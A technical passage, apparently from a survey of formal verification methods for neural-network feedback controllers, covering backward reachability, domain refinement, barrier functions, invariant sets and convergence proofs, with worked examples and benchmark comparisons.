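The first backward set for the quadrotor lay entirely inside the obstacle, so no state outside the obstacle can enter it in one step. The calculation could therefore stop after the first step instead of covering the planned six.

Backward sets can prove safety when forward sets cannot. In one experiment by Rober and colleagues, a robot starts in a unit square centred at (−5, 0) and has to pass a square obstacle at the origin. It passes above or below the obstacle, depending on where in the starting square it begins. A convex forward set has to cover both routes and the space between them, including the obstacle, so the forward tool raised a false alarm. The true reachable set probably bends around the front of the obstacle, because in the vector field that the network was trained to imitate, a robot exactly on the axis slows down and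 stops at x = −2. Because the controller steers away from the obstacle, the backward sets stayed close to it and did not touch the starting square. They took 2 seconds to compute, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward sets.

In a nonlinear version of this experiment, the backward sets exposed a fault in the controller. They extended to the right of the obstacle, so the robot could apparently drive into it from that side. The network had learned headings between 0 and 2π, which both mean "right". Just above the positive x-axis it outputs a heading near 0, and just below it a heading near 2π. A ReLU network is continuous, so somewhere in between it outputs π, which points straight at the obstacle. The robot started on the left, so the loop was still verified for nine steps. If the headings had ranged from −π to π, the same fault would have appeared on the left and made the system unsafe.

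### Domain refinement

The box from step 4 contains every state that may reach the target, so the algorithm can go back to step 3 and bound the network over this smaller box without losing any of them. The tighter bounds then give an even smaller box. For the band [0.6, 0.8], this *domain refinement* becomes exact in four rounds:

| Round | Box on which the network is bounded | Resulting outer set |
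|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.4, 1.333] | [0.756, 1.2] |
| 2 | [0.756, 1.2] | [0.989, 1.2] |
| 3 | [0.989, 1.2] | [1.062, 1.2] |
| 4 | [1.062, 1.2] | [1.067, 1.2] |

In round 4 the whole box lies above 1, so the second neuron is always on and its bounds are exact.

Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei introduced domain refinement for linear plants in 2023, in an algorithm called DRIP. Akinwande and colleagues extend it to nonlinear plants in their paper on FaBRIC, and call the extension DRiPy. DRiPy starts from the operating region, so it does not need input limits. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round reduces the volume by less than about 1%.

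They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues, over five backward steps on three competition benchmarks. The table gives the results for the medium-sized controllers. TORA is the cart with a rotating actuator.

| Benchmark (states) | HyBReach-MILP: volume, time | DRiPy: volume, time | Reduction in volume | Average reduction per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (4) | 0.139, 1.1 s | 0.041, 5.2 s | 3.4 times | 1.4 times |
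| Unicycle (4) | 1,700, 4,981 s | 42, 125 s | 40 times | 2.5 times |
| Attitude control (6) | 373,000, 1,903 s | 125, 1,060 s | over 2,900 times | 3.8 times |

The figure for attitude control is less impressive than it looks because HyBReach-MILP often hit the limit of 900 seconds per solver call, and an interrupted call returns a loose bound. Its box for attitude control fills 63% of the operating region. Compared with DRiPy without refinement, refinement alone reduced the volume by a factor of about 200 on attitude control and 3.6 on the unicycle.

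The proof also assumes that the system stays in the operating region. These calculations require every state of a run to lie in that region, so they miss runs that leave it and later return to hit the target. The region listed for the unicycle limits its speed to [−1, 1], but it starts at about 1.5. Backward sets restricted to that region could never contain the initial states, so the lack of overlap would not prove that the unicycle avoids the target.

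### Exact sets from the network's graph

The exact hybrid-zonotope method of Zhang and colleagues starts from the network's *graph*, the set of all pairs (x, N(x)) with x in the operating region. It keeps the pairs for which the linear plant's next state lies in the target, then drops N(x) from each pair.

In the one-dimensional loop, the graph over [−3, 3] consists of three line segments in the plane of x and u. The condition 0.6 ≤ 1.5x + u ≤ 0.8 describes a slanted strip that crosses the graph only where u = −1. The exact backward set is therefore the interval from x = 1.067 to x = 1.2, and computing it requires no refinement.

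This construction only stacks matrices, without solving an optimisation problem. For a double integrator and a network with 15 hidden neurons, computing five backward sets took 0.045 seconds. The slower step comes afterwards, when a solver checks whether a set contains any initial state. The fifth set has 85 binary factors, one per step for each hidden neuron and for two more neurons that clip the output. This gives up to 2⁸⁵ combinations, but the solver finished all the checks in 0.64 seconds. Because the sets are exact, the check gives a definite answer whether or not the system is safe. Here it proved safety, while both algorithms from the first paper by Rober and colleagues raised false alarms after 1.2 and 11.7 seconds.

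*Hybrid Zonotope Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2024) applies the approach to nonlinear plants. Replacing such a plant with piecewise-linear bounds gives an outer approximation of the set instead of the exact set.

In 2026, Zhang and Xu extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. In their loops, one recurrent network models the plant and another controls it. The next state depends on the memory as well as the state x, so repeating a one-step calculation backwards does not work. Zhang and Xu assume that the memory is zero at the start and construct the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ) of an initial state and the state at time t. The backward set contains every x₁ paired with an xₜ in the target, and the forward set contains every xₜ paired with an x₁ in the initial set.

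They generally prefer forward sets for verification because a forward calculation starts from a small initial set, on which few neurons are undecided, while a backward one usually has to cover the whole operating region. In their example of two carts joined by springs, the forward calculation left only nine neuron activations undecided over the horizon. Backward sets become useful when verification fails, because they identify the initial states that cause the violation.

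### Inner sets for goals

To find inner sets, Sidrane and Tumova (2026), in *BURNS*, borrow an idea from the verification of image classifiers, where an algorithm looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its label. BURNS samples a state x_d that reaches the goal G in k steps and then finds the nearest state that does not:

minimise ε subject to ‖x − x_d‖ ≤ ε and Fᵏ(x) not in the interior of G.

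Every state less than the optimal ε away from x_d reaches the goal, so the ball of that radius is an inner set. For the goal [−0.5, 0.5] and two steps in the one-dimensional loop, the counterexample nearest to the sample x_d = 1 is at 1.333, so the ball is [0.667, 1.333]. The sample x_d = 0 gives [−1.333, 1.333], the whole must-reach set. BURNS takes the union of the balls from many samples. To verify a goal-reaching requirement, it checks that the balls for all steps up to the horizon together cover the initial set.

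When the plant is nonlinear, BURNS solves this problem for an enclosure of the plant. The enclosure can add false counterexamples but cannot remove real ones, so the balls can only shrink. An outer approximation of the plant thus gives an inner approximation of the backward set. The argument in *BURNS* assumes that the solver finds the true minimum. If the solver stops early, it may have missed a nearer counterexample, and the ball may be too large. The solver's proven lower bound on ε would still be safe to use.

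Akinwande and colleagues separate guessing from proving. Their algorithms propose a box and run an ordinary forward calculation from it. If the resulting outer approximation lies inside the goal, every state in the box must reach the goal, however the algorithm chose the box. They test three ways of choosing it, all of which start from an outer set:

- SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre, with a separate factor for each axis, until the forward check succeeds.
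- CRISP samples the outer box and finds a large box inside the convex hull of the samples that reach the goal. If the true set has a hole, the hull covers the hole, and the forward check may reject the candidate.
- CLEAN finds a large box that contains none of the samples that miss the goal. This handles holes but needs binary variables for every such sample.

The table shows the volume and time for five steps with the medium-sized controllers.

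| Benchmark | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.00064, 33 s | 0.00002, 7 s | 0.00038, 9 s | 0.000002, 7 s |
| Unicycle | no volume, 1,524 s | 0.0059, 126 s | 0.034, 117 s | 0.015, 36 s |
| Attitude control | failed | 0.00013, 18,528 s | 0.00067, 5,724 s | 0.00045, 14,280 s |

BURNS found the largest set on TORA but no usable set on the harder problems. It looks for its samples in the whole operating region, and in the six dimensions of attitude control even 50 million samples were barely enough to find states that reach the goal. CRISP samples only the outer set, which is far smaller. (Akinwande and colleagues used their own reimplementation of BURNS, so the original might perform differently.)

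The outer volumes are for the avoid set and these inner volumes are for the goal, so their ratio does not measure how tightly the computed sets bound a true backward set. For TORA, the outer volume of 0.041 is about 110 times CRISP's inner volume, but the avoid set limits the cart's position to [−0.2, 0.2], while the goal requires a position in [0.5, 1.5]. A state that leads to the goal in five steps cannot be in the avoid set at that time, so the two true backward sets share no states. Measuring the tightness would require outer and inner sets for the same target.

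Inner sets can also help to choose the commands. *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability* (Zhang, Winn and colleagues, 2025) computes inner sets for nonlinear plants by representing a ReLU network's graph as a union of constrained zonotopes. An optimisation procedure then uses these sets to find a sequence of commands that takes the plant to the goal.

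### Joining forward and backward sets

Forward sets tend to become looser with every step away from the initial set, and backward sets with every step away from the target. FaBRIC therefore splits the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps and compares the sets where they meet:

- For a goal, the outer forward set at step F must lie inside the inner must-reach set for B steps.
- For an unsafe set, the forward sets up to step F must not touch it. The forward set at step F must also not touch any outer may-reach set for 0 to B steps.

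In the one-dimensional loop, two forward steps take the starting states [1, 1.6] to [0.25, 1.1]. This interval lies inside [−1.333, 1.333], the set of states that reach the goal [−0.5, 0.5] in two more steps. These two results prove that every trajectory from [1, 1.6] is in the goal after four steps.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with the forward algorithm OvertPoly on its own. FaBRIC used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for attitude control. A single forward run tests both the goal and the avoid set, but FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. The times for the large controllers, in seconds, are:

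| Benchmark | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, avoid set | FaBRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the unicycle, FaBRIC is over 7 times faster for each property separately but only 3.7 times faster for both together. It is slower on TORA, where the forward run takes only a few seconds. On attitude control, it is faster for the avoid set but takes twice as long overall.

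The unicycle result is surprising because the backward sets replace only the last 3 of 50 steps. This is probably because the forward method handles up to ten steps in one MILP, and shortening the last of these problems saves a disproportionate amount of time. A better forward algorithm could achieve the same speedup. CLIPPER verified the competition's version of the unicycle in 79 seconds with forward analysis alone, although with a different controller. So far, the evidence for combining forward and backward analysis comes from one benchmark and one forward algorithm.

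### Value functions on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns a number to every state instead of constructing a set directly. In the one-dimensional loop, let l(x) = 3 − |x| be the margin to the limit, which is negative for failure states. The *value function* Vₖ(x) is the smallest margin that can occur within k steps if the disturbance d is as harmful as possible:

V₀(x) = l(x), and Vₖ₊₁(x) is the smaller of l(x) and the minimum over d of Vₖ(F(x) + d).

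The states with Vₖ(x) < 0 form the may-reach set. For example, the run from 2.5 without a disturbance has margins of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.125, so V₂(2.5) = −0.125 and the run fails within two steps. From 1.5, the margin never falls below its initial value of 1.5. The value function therefore also shows how close a safe run comes to failure.

In continuous time, with s as the length of the horizon, the recursion becomes the differential equation

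∂V/∂s = min(0, min over d of ∇V · f(x, N(x), d)),

a Hamilton–Jacobi equation. If no controller exists yet, the command that maximises the value replaces N(x). In the one-dimensional loop without a disturbance, this moves the limit of the failing states from 2 to 2.4, the edge of the largest controlled invariant set.

A program usually stores V at grid points and interpolates between them. It only has to evaluate the network at these points, so the architecture and the number of neurons hardly matter. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, attitude control needs 10¹² points. Akinwande and colleagues describe the method as naturally suited to backward analysis but computationally demanding because of this growth. Interpolation also introduces errors. Where V is convex between grid points, linear interpolation overestimates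 it, and the computed set can miss states that lead to failure. A proof would have to include a bound on this error.

The same recursion also works when the controller does not know the state exactly. If the sensor reads x + e instead of x, the next state is 1.5x + N(x + e), and the recursion takes the minimum over all possible errors e. In the one-dimensional loop, any sensor error smaller than 1 leaves the limit at 2, because the network's output near 2 is −1 and an error of that size does not change it. A disturbance of 0.1 on the state, however, moves the limit to 1.8.

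## Proving that the loop never leaves a set

Forward and backward sets cover a limited number of steps, but an invariant set covers all time. Proving that a given set is invariant requires analyzing only one step of the loop.

### The one-step test

Let S be a set of states, X the constraint set and U the set of admissible inputs. Suppose that

- S ⊆ X
- N(S) ⊆ U
- F(S) ⊆ S.

Then every run that starts in S satisfies the state and input constraints forever. The proof is by induction. The initial state is in S, and whenever the current state is in S, the next one is too, because F(S) ⊆ S. So every state of the run is in S, which means that it is also in X and that the network's command there is in U.

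Karg and Lucia state the test in this form for polytopes and check it with MILPs, one for each face of S and one for each face of U. If the network clips its output to the input limits, N(S) ⊆ U holds automatically, and only the MILPs for the faces of S are needed.

In the one-dimensional example, the set S = [−1.5, 1.5] lies inside [−3, 3], and the network's output never exceeds 1 in magnitude, which is within the actuator's limit of 1.2. The remaining condition to check is F(S) ⊆ S. Interval arithmetic bounds 1.5x by [−2.25, 2.25] and the output by [−1, 1], so it bounds the next state by [−3.25, 3.25]. The test fails because this interval is not contained in S.

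Linear bounds succeed. On S both neurons are undecided, with arguments in [−0.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 0.5]. An upper bound on N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1) needs a lower line for the first neuron and the chord (x + 1.5)/6 for the second. With slope 1 for the lower line,

N(x) ≤ 1 − (x + 1) + (x + 1.5)/6 = −5x/6 + 0.25.

Adding 1.5x gives F(x) ≤ 2x/3 + 0.25, which is at most 1.25 on S. By symmetry F(x) is at least −1.25, so F(S) lies inside S. With slope α, the bound at x = 1.5 is 3.75 − 2.5α, so the test fails for every α below 0.9. With an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1, the next state still lies inside S, in [−1.35, 1.35].

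Interval arithmetic also succeeds if we split S into four pieces of width 0.75. On [0.75, 1.5], 1.5x lies in [1.125, 2.25] and the output lies in [−1, −0.75], so the next state lies in [0.125, 1.5]. The piece [0, 0.75] leads to [−0.75, 1.125], and the other two pieces are mirror images of these. All four resulting intervals lie in S. Splitting works better here than in a long forward calculation because the test takes only one step, so the error can't accumulate.

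### Returning after several steps

A weaker test lets the state leave S as long as it is back after k steps, so that Fᵏ(S) ⊆ S. In that case the union

S ∪ F(S) ∪ … ∪ Fᵏ⁻¹(S)

is invariant, because F maps each set in it into the next one and the last one back into S. For the constraints to hold for ever, every set in this union has to lie in X, and the network's outputs on every one of them have to lie in U. Checking S alone is not enough.

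The two-state loop x⁺ = Mx from the discussion of wrapping shows why a two-step test must also check the constraint at the step in between. Let S be the square with half-widths of 0.9. M takes the corner (0.9, −0.9) to (1.004, 0.709), which is outside the square, so the one-step test fails. After two steps the reachable set has half-widths of 0.331 and 0.522, so the two-step test succeeds. Suppose the constraint is |x₁| ≤ 1. The whole square satisfies it, and the state is back in the square at every second step, but the run from that corner violates the constraint at step 1, where x₁ = 1.004. If the limit is 1.1 instead, the proof succeeds.

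Outer approximations are enough for all these checks. A larger k gives the loop more time to bring the state back, but the computed sets also become looser with every step. In the one-dimensional example, a larger k does not help for intervals. F is increasing there, so an endpoint that moves outwards at the first step keeps moving outwards.

### Nagumo's condition in continuous time

In continuous time there is no next step, and Nagumo's boundary condition takes the place of the one-step test. Let the loop follow ẋ = f(x), and let S be a polytope with faces cᵢᵀx = dᵢ, where cᵢ points outwards. S is invariant exactly when

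cᵢᵀf(x) ≤ 0 at every point x of face i, for every i,

which means that the velocity never points out through a face. (This assumes that f determines a unique run from each state, as it does for a smooth plant with a ReLU network.) For the continuous version of the one-dimensional plant, ẋ = a(x + 2u), the interval [−1.5, 1.5] takes two evaluations. At 1.5 the velocity is a(1.5 − 2) = −0.5a, and at −1.5 it is 0.5a. Since a is positive, both point inwards.

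With two or more state variables, each face contains infinitely many points. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) reduces the check to finitely many points when the plant is linear and the network is piecewise affine, as ReLU networks are. The network's activation regions cut each face into smaller polytopes. On each piece, f is affine, so cᵢᵀf(x) is largest at a corner, and checking the corners is enough. If a corner fails, the set is not invariant, so the check never returns "unknown".

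The set may also have holes. Jouret and colleagues allow a polytope with several open polytopes cut out of it as obstacles. On the face of an obstacle the inequality reverses, because the velocity must not point into the obstacle. Their algorithm finds the activation regions layer by layer and drops every region that does not touch the boundary of the set, so it does not have to subdivide those regions in later layers.

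Their main example is a robot in the plane whose velocity the network sets directly. It has to stay in the square [−5, 5]² and avoid two obstacles. A second example is a row of wagons joined by springs and dampers, with two state variables per wagon. They ran both on a 2016 laptop:

| System | States | Hidden neurons | Activation regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 | 32 | 125 | 28 s |
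| Robot | 2 | 256 | 973 | 1,263 s |
| Robot | 2 | 512 | 1,835 | 4,541 s |
| Wagons | 2 | 16 | 37 | 6 s |
| Wagons | 8 | 16 | 8,120 | 1,629 s |

The number of regions grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, but much faster with the number of states.

The wagon times measure how long the check takes, not how long a successful proof takes, because no controller can make the tested set invariant. The set allows positions from 0 to 1 and speeds no greater than the value of the position. It therefore contains a wagon at position 1 with velocity 0.5, which moves past 1 an instant later whatever force the controller applies.

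A box of positions and velocities also cannot be invariant if the controller sets only forces and the velocity range includes outward motion, because some states at the position limit are still moving outwards. An invariant set has to allow less outward velocity as the position approaches its limit, so it needs slanted or curved faces. The robot avoids this problem only because its network commands velocity directly.

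Nagumo's condition, as used here, also assumes that the network updates its command continuously. A digital controller holds each command until the next sample, so the command applied at the boundary is based on a slightly earlier state. The proof does not cover that delay.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B describes a set by its sign:

S = {x : B(x) ≥ 0}.

This is the sublevel set of −B at 0, and some authors use the opposite sign for B. The rate at which B changes along a run is ∇B(x)·f(x), so Nagumo's condition requires this rate to be at least 0 wherever B(x) = 0. A verifier works with regions and would find it awkward to isolate that curve. The usual condition therefore applies to the whole set:

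∇B(x)·f(x) + αB(x) ≥ 0 for every x ∈ S, with a constant α > 0.

Inside S, B may decrease, but no faster than exponential decay. A run that starts with B = B₀ has B ≥ B₀e^(−αt) at time t, so B never becomes negative. On the boundary the condition reduces to Nagumo's. The discrete-time counterpart is B(F(x)) ≥ (1 − α)B(x) with 0 < α ≤ 1. (Lyapunov functions, which prove convergence, also have invariant sublevel sets.)

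The condition on a *control barrier function* uses the best admissible input at each state instead of the network's command, so it proves that S is controlled invariant. It doesn't prove that a particular network keeps the state in S, unless a filter corrects any command that would violate the condition.

Many recent barrier functions are neural networks, because a network can describe more complicated sets than a low-degree polynomial can. Training produces only a candidate, and the verifier then has to bound the network's gradient as well as its value. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, do this with linear bounds. The gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer. They bound the entries of each matrix with affine functions, then bound the products of these entries with affine functions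 too. They approximate the plant with a first-order Taylor expansion and a proven bound on its error.

On a small simplex (a triangle if there are two states), the whole condition then becomes a linear inequality, so the algorithm only needs to check it at the corners. If the bounds give neither a proof nor a counterexample, the algorithm splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again.

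Vertovec and colleagues used linear bounds to verify barrier functions on six benchmarks, which include two-state systems and a four-state cart-pole. Verification took between 1.66 and 2,147 seconds on an old graphics card. On four of the six, they compared their method with dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas. dReal finished two, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, while linear bounds took 1.66 and 5.83 seconds. It timed out on the other two, including one with a barrier network of 512 hidden neurons, which linear bounds verified in 145 seconds. The slowest of the six had a network with only 128 hidden neurons but needed about three million simplices, so network size was not the main factor in the verification time.

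The verified formula has a gap. It requires B to be negative at every state in the analysed region that violates the constraint. In the cart-pole benchmark, the constraint limits only the cart's position, while the region also limits both velocities and keeps the pole's angle within 30°. The formula does not require B to be negative at these other limits. If B is not negative there, the pole could tilt past 30° while B is still positive, and the proof does not cover what happens next. Checking that B is negative along the edge of the region would close the gap.

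### Computing the largest invariant set

All of these tests need a candidate set. Backward iteration constructs one by starting from the constraint set and removing the states that leave:

S₀ = X, and Sₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ Sₖ : F(x) ∈ Sₖ}.

Sₖ contains the states that stay in X for k steps. If a round removes nothing from Sₖ, F maps Sₖ into itself, so Sₖ is invariant. It is then also the largest invariant set in X, because no round removes a state in an invariant subset of X.

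For the loop x⁺ = Mx with the square as constraint set, the iteration stops after two rounds. The first round cuts off two triangles, at the corners (0.9, −0.9) and (−0.9, 0.9), which make up 1.1% of the square's area. The second round removes nothing, because every state in the square is back inside it two steps later. The remaining hexagon is the safe set. The iteration also stops for every stable linear loop with a bounded constraint set X around the equilibrium. From some step K on, the image of X stays inside X, so the constraints at later steps remove no more states.

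In the one-dimensional loop with X = [−3, 3], by contrast, the iteration never reaches the safe set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those within the backward threshold, |x| ≤ 2 + (2/3)ᵏ. None of these intervals is invariant, since F moves the endpoint 2 + (2/3)ᵏ out to 2 + (2/3)ᵏ⁻¹. The iteration never finishes because the equilibrium at 2, on the edge of the safe set, is unstable. States just beyond it can take arbitrarily long to leave X, so no finite number of rounds removes them all.

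One way around this is to start with an invariant set and enlarge it. If Ω is an invariant subset of X, the set of states in X that F maps into Ω contains Ω, so it is also invariant. If we start with [−1, 1] and repeat this step k times, we get the interval |x| ≤ 2 − (2/3)ᵏ, which is invariant for every k.

If no invariant set is available to start from, the shrinking iteration can include a margin instead:

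Sₖ₊₁ = {x ∈ X : F(x) ∈ 0.98Sₖ}.

In the example, seven rounds give the interval [−1.978, 1.978]. This interval is invariant because F maps it to [−1.967, 1.967], which lies inside it. The margin makes the interval about 1% narrower than the safe set.

The shape of the sets is often the main difficulty for larger networks. The states that F maps into a polytope can form a separate polytope in every activation region, so the number of polytopes can multiply with each round.

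### Unions, intersections and convex hulls

If two sets are invariant under the same loop, their union is also invariant, because the next state after any state in either set is in that same set. A verifier can therefore prove that several simple sets are invariant separately and accept any initial state that lies in at least one of them. The intersection is invariant too, since the next state after any state in both sets is also in both.

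Filling in the space between the sets can make an invariant set lose its invariance. Under the map x⁺ = 5x(1 − x), the two-point set {0, 1} is invariant because both points go to 0. Its convex hull [0, 1] is not invariant, because 0.5 goes to 1.25. The hull can also break the constraint by covering an obstacle that the invariant set surrounds.

Linear loops are an exception, because a linear map takes a weighted average of states to the same weighted average of their images. For x⁺ = Mx, the union of the square and its image is invariant, and so is the convex hull of that union, a hexagon whose corners are the square's four corners and ±(1.004, 0.709).

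Some of these rules change for controlled invariant sets. The union of two such sets is still controlled invariant, but their intersection may not be, because the two sets may require different inputs at the same state. The convex hull of a controlled invariant set is also controlled invariant if the plant is linear and the set of admissible inputs is convex, because the controller can average the inputs with the same weights as the states. A fixed network generally does not output that average, so the convex hull of a set that is invariant under the network needs its own proof.

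### Learning coordinates in which the set is a box

Song and colleagues search for invariant sets of controllers that they cannot change, as when a manufacturer submits one for certification. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, accepts only boxes as input sets, and invariant sets are rarely boxes. They therefore train an invertible neural network T that maps the states to new coordinates, in which the closed-loop map is

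G(z) = T(F(T⁻¹(z))).

The candidate is always the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ in the new coordinates. Training adjusts T until sampled runs that start in the cube stay inside it. The samples come from the interior and boundary of the cube, from an adversarial search for points whose runs leave it, and from boundary points that caused problems earlier in training. The loss penalises any run that leaves a slightly smaller cube within three steps, to leave the verifier some margin.

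α,β-CROWN then runs the one-step test on the cube. If G maps the cube into itself, the set T⁻¹([−1, 1]ⁿ) is invariant in the original coordinates, because T takes each of its states into the cube, G keeps the point there, and T⁻¹ takes it back into the set.

The method found an invariant set for all 45 controllers that they tried. Domain experts had specified the size of set that they would prefer:

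| System | States | Controllers | Neurons in each | Median volume | Preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 128 | 1.307 | 1.8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 128 | 0.346 | 0.896 |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 5 | 24 | 0.012 | 51.2 |

The baseline found none, but the comparison is not very informative because the baseline normally adjusts the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had to switch that off.

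Six states is a lot for a result of this kind, but the aircraft sets are tiny. The median extents along the six axes give a box with a volume of about 4.2, and a typical set fills only about 0.3% of the box around it, whereas a six-dimensional ball would fill 8%. The sets must therefore be very thin in some directions that don't line up with the axes, and a small disturbance could push the state out.

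Passing this test proves only that F(S) ⊆ S. The training loss has no term for the constraint set X, so S ⊆ X needs a separate check. That check could well fail, because some of the cart-pole sets were over four times as wide along one axis as the experts preferred. The proof also covers only the sampling instants. To cover the motion between them, Song and colleagues propose enlarging the set by a bound on the discretisation error and checking the enlarged set against the unsafe states. They suggest that the enlargement can be ignored in practice if the sampling period is short enough. This is reasonable engineering, but it leaves safety between samples unproven.

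### Training the controller to fit the set

If the controller can still be changed, one can choose the set first and train the network to keep the state in it. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for non-convex sets. It represents the next states as a hybrid zonotope and trains the network until they all lie in the set. The paper demonstrates the method on a small example, a double integrator controlled by a network with one hidden layer of three neurons. Training started from a deliberately bad controller and succeeded after 625 iterations.

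*ShardNet* (2026) describes networks that keep the state in a given union of polytopes by construction, so training can affect performance but not safety. This works only if the union is already controlled invariant. According to the paper, that condition is hard to meet, which in practice limits this and similar methods to simple systems.

No amount of training can get around the condition, so it makes sense to compute the largest controlled invariant set before choosing the region.

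### The largest controlled invariant set

Ye and colleagues use boxes to approximate this set from inside and outside. For the inner approximation, the algorithm maintains a union of boxes C, which starts as the whole constraint set. In each round, it searches for a single input for each box that takes all the box's states into C. If it finds one, it keeps the box. Otherwise it halves the box, or discards it if its width has already reached a chosen minimum ε. When a round changes nothing, every remaining box has an input that keeps its states in C, so C is controlled invariant.

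In the one-dimensional example with inputs up to 1.2 and a minimum width of 0.375, the algorithm shrinks [−3, 3] to [−2.625, 2.625], then to [−2.25, 2.25], and stops. Exact iteration would keep approaching the true answer, [−2.4, 2.4], without reaching it. The algorithm shrinks the set past that limit because it discards whole boxes, so its result omits a strip 0.15 wide on each side. With a minimum width of 6/1,024, the result is [−2.396, 2.396]. The algorithm always stops, because X contains only finitely many boxes at a given resolution and C never grows.

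The search for an input needs only a finite number of tests. For each box, Ye and colleagues enclose the next state in another box whose edges are affine functions of the input u. Whether this enclosure lies in C can change only when one of its edges crosses an edge of a box in C. Each such crossing is a hyperplane in the space of inputs, and the hyperplanes divide the admissible inputs into finitely many regions. Within a region, either every input keeps the enclosure in C or none does, so one test per region is enough.

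Take the box [1.5, 2.25] and C = [−2.25, 2.25]. The next states fill [2.25 + u, 3.375 + u], and the upper edge crosses 2.25 at u = −1.125. The midpoint of [−1.2, −1.125] leads to [1.0875, 2.2125], which lies in C, so the box stays. The midpoint of [−1.125, 1.2] leads to states as high as 3.41 and fails. (The edges between the boxes in C add more crossings, but they do not change the answer here.)

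A second calculation finds boxes that are certainly outside. A box is outside if every admissible input takes all its states out of X or into boxes already found to be outside. The boxes in neither group remain undecided, and their total size shrinks as the resolution increases.

Both experiments have two states. In the first, a car has to stay within 0.75 m of the centre of its lane, and a small ReLU network with hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons models its motion. Computing the inner set took between 0.22 and 3.81 seconds, depending on the resolution and the steering limit. In the second, a vehicle moves through a turbulent flow that does not change with time. A tanh network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons models the flow. Computing the inner set took 79.5, 245.1 and 2,056 seconds with minimum widths of 1/1,024, 1/2,048 and 1/4,096 of the region's width.

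In both experiments the network models all or part of the plant, and the algorithm is free to choose the input. The result therefore shows which states some controller could keep within the constraints, whereas the one-step test concerns the states that a given network does keep there.

The same sorting of boxes would work for a fixed controller if bounds on the network's output replaced the search over inputs. With exact bounds and a minimum box width of 0.375, the sorting would stop at [−1.875, 1.875], just inside the safe set [−2, 2].

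## Proving convergence to the equilibrium

A state that starts in an invariant set stays there, but it need not converge to the equilibrium. It can stay at another equilibrium, as it does at 2 in the one-dimensional loop, or circle forever. Proving convergence therefore takes a second argument. One common approach is to show that the runs enter a small set around the equilibrium where the loop is linear. Another is to find a function of the state that decreases at every step.

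Both aim at *asymptotic stability*, which requires the equilibrium 0 to be stable and attractive. It is *stable* if runs that start near it stay near it, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ implies ‖xₖ‖ < ε for every k. It is *attractive* if all runs from some neighbourhood converge to it. An attractive equilibrium need not be stable. Under the rule x⁺ = 2x for |x| < 1 and x⁺ = 0 otherwise, every run ends at 0, but the run from 10⁻⁹ first grows past 1.

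### Reaching a terminal set

Take a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu and a ReLU network whose equilibrium region E contains 0 in its interior. On E the network is affine, N(x) = Lx + c. Karg and Lucia prove that every run from the initial set X₀ converges to 0 under four conditions:

1. The offset c is zero.
2. Every eigenvalue of M = A + BL has modulus below 1.
3. A *terminal set* Ω inside E is invariant under x⁺ = Mx, and its states and their commands respect the constraints.
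4. For some k, the reachable set Rₖ(X₀) lies inside Ω.

By condition 4, the state xₖ is in Ω. Since Ω lies in E and c is zero, the next state is Mxₖ, which is also in Ω by condition 3. Repeating this gives xₖ₊ⱼ = Mʲxₖ for every j, and Mʲ tends to zero by condition 2, so the state converges to 0. For stability, note that the powers of M stretch a vector by at most some factor C. If δ is small enough that the ball of radius Cδ around 0 lies in E, a run that starts within δ of 0 follows the same linear law and stays within Cδ of 0.

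Karg and Lucia check condition 4 with MILPs that cover all k steps at once. The theorem does not guarantee that the constraints hold during the first k steps, so they also run the one-step invariance test on X₀.

In the one-dimensional loop, E = [−1, 1], the offset is zero, M = 0.5, and E can serve as Ω. Every trajectory that starts in [−1.99, 1.99] is in Ω after 12 steps. Including starting points up to 1.9999 raises this to 23 steps, and no finite k is enough for every starting point below 2.

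Karg and Lucia point out that a network without biases automatically meets condition 1. Such a network is still a poor candidate, because its first-layer switching lines all pass through 0. Several cone-shaped activation regions therefore meet at 0, and no single linear law holds around it. If M has complex eigenvalues, as it does for any loop that spirals in the plane, every run eventually leaves its cone, so the only terminal set is the point 0.

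### Why the equilibrium region will not do

Showing that the runs reach E, where a stable linear law applies, does not prove convergence without condition 3, because the law can carry the state out of the region in which it holds. In Karg and Lucia's example, the state (0.8, −1.3) lies in the equilibrium region, but one linear step takes it to about (1.12, 0.71), which is outside.

Such a run may never converge. Consider the loop

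F(x) = −0.9x − 0.475 ReLU(x − 0.5).

Its equilibrium region is x ≤ 0.5, where the law x⁺ = −0.9x has no offset and its eigenvalue, −0.9, is stable. Yet F(−1) = 0.9 and F(0.9) = −1, so a run from −1 alternates between these two states forever and is in the equilibrium region at every second step. The largest invariant set in the region is [−0.556, 0.5]. It excludes −1, so the theorem correctly does not prove convergence from −1.

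Finding Ω is routine because it only involves the linear law. The shrinking iteration for the largest invariant set can start from the part of E where that law satisfies the constraints.

### Adjusting the last layer

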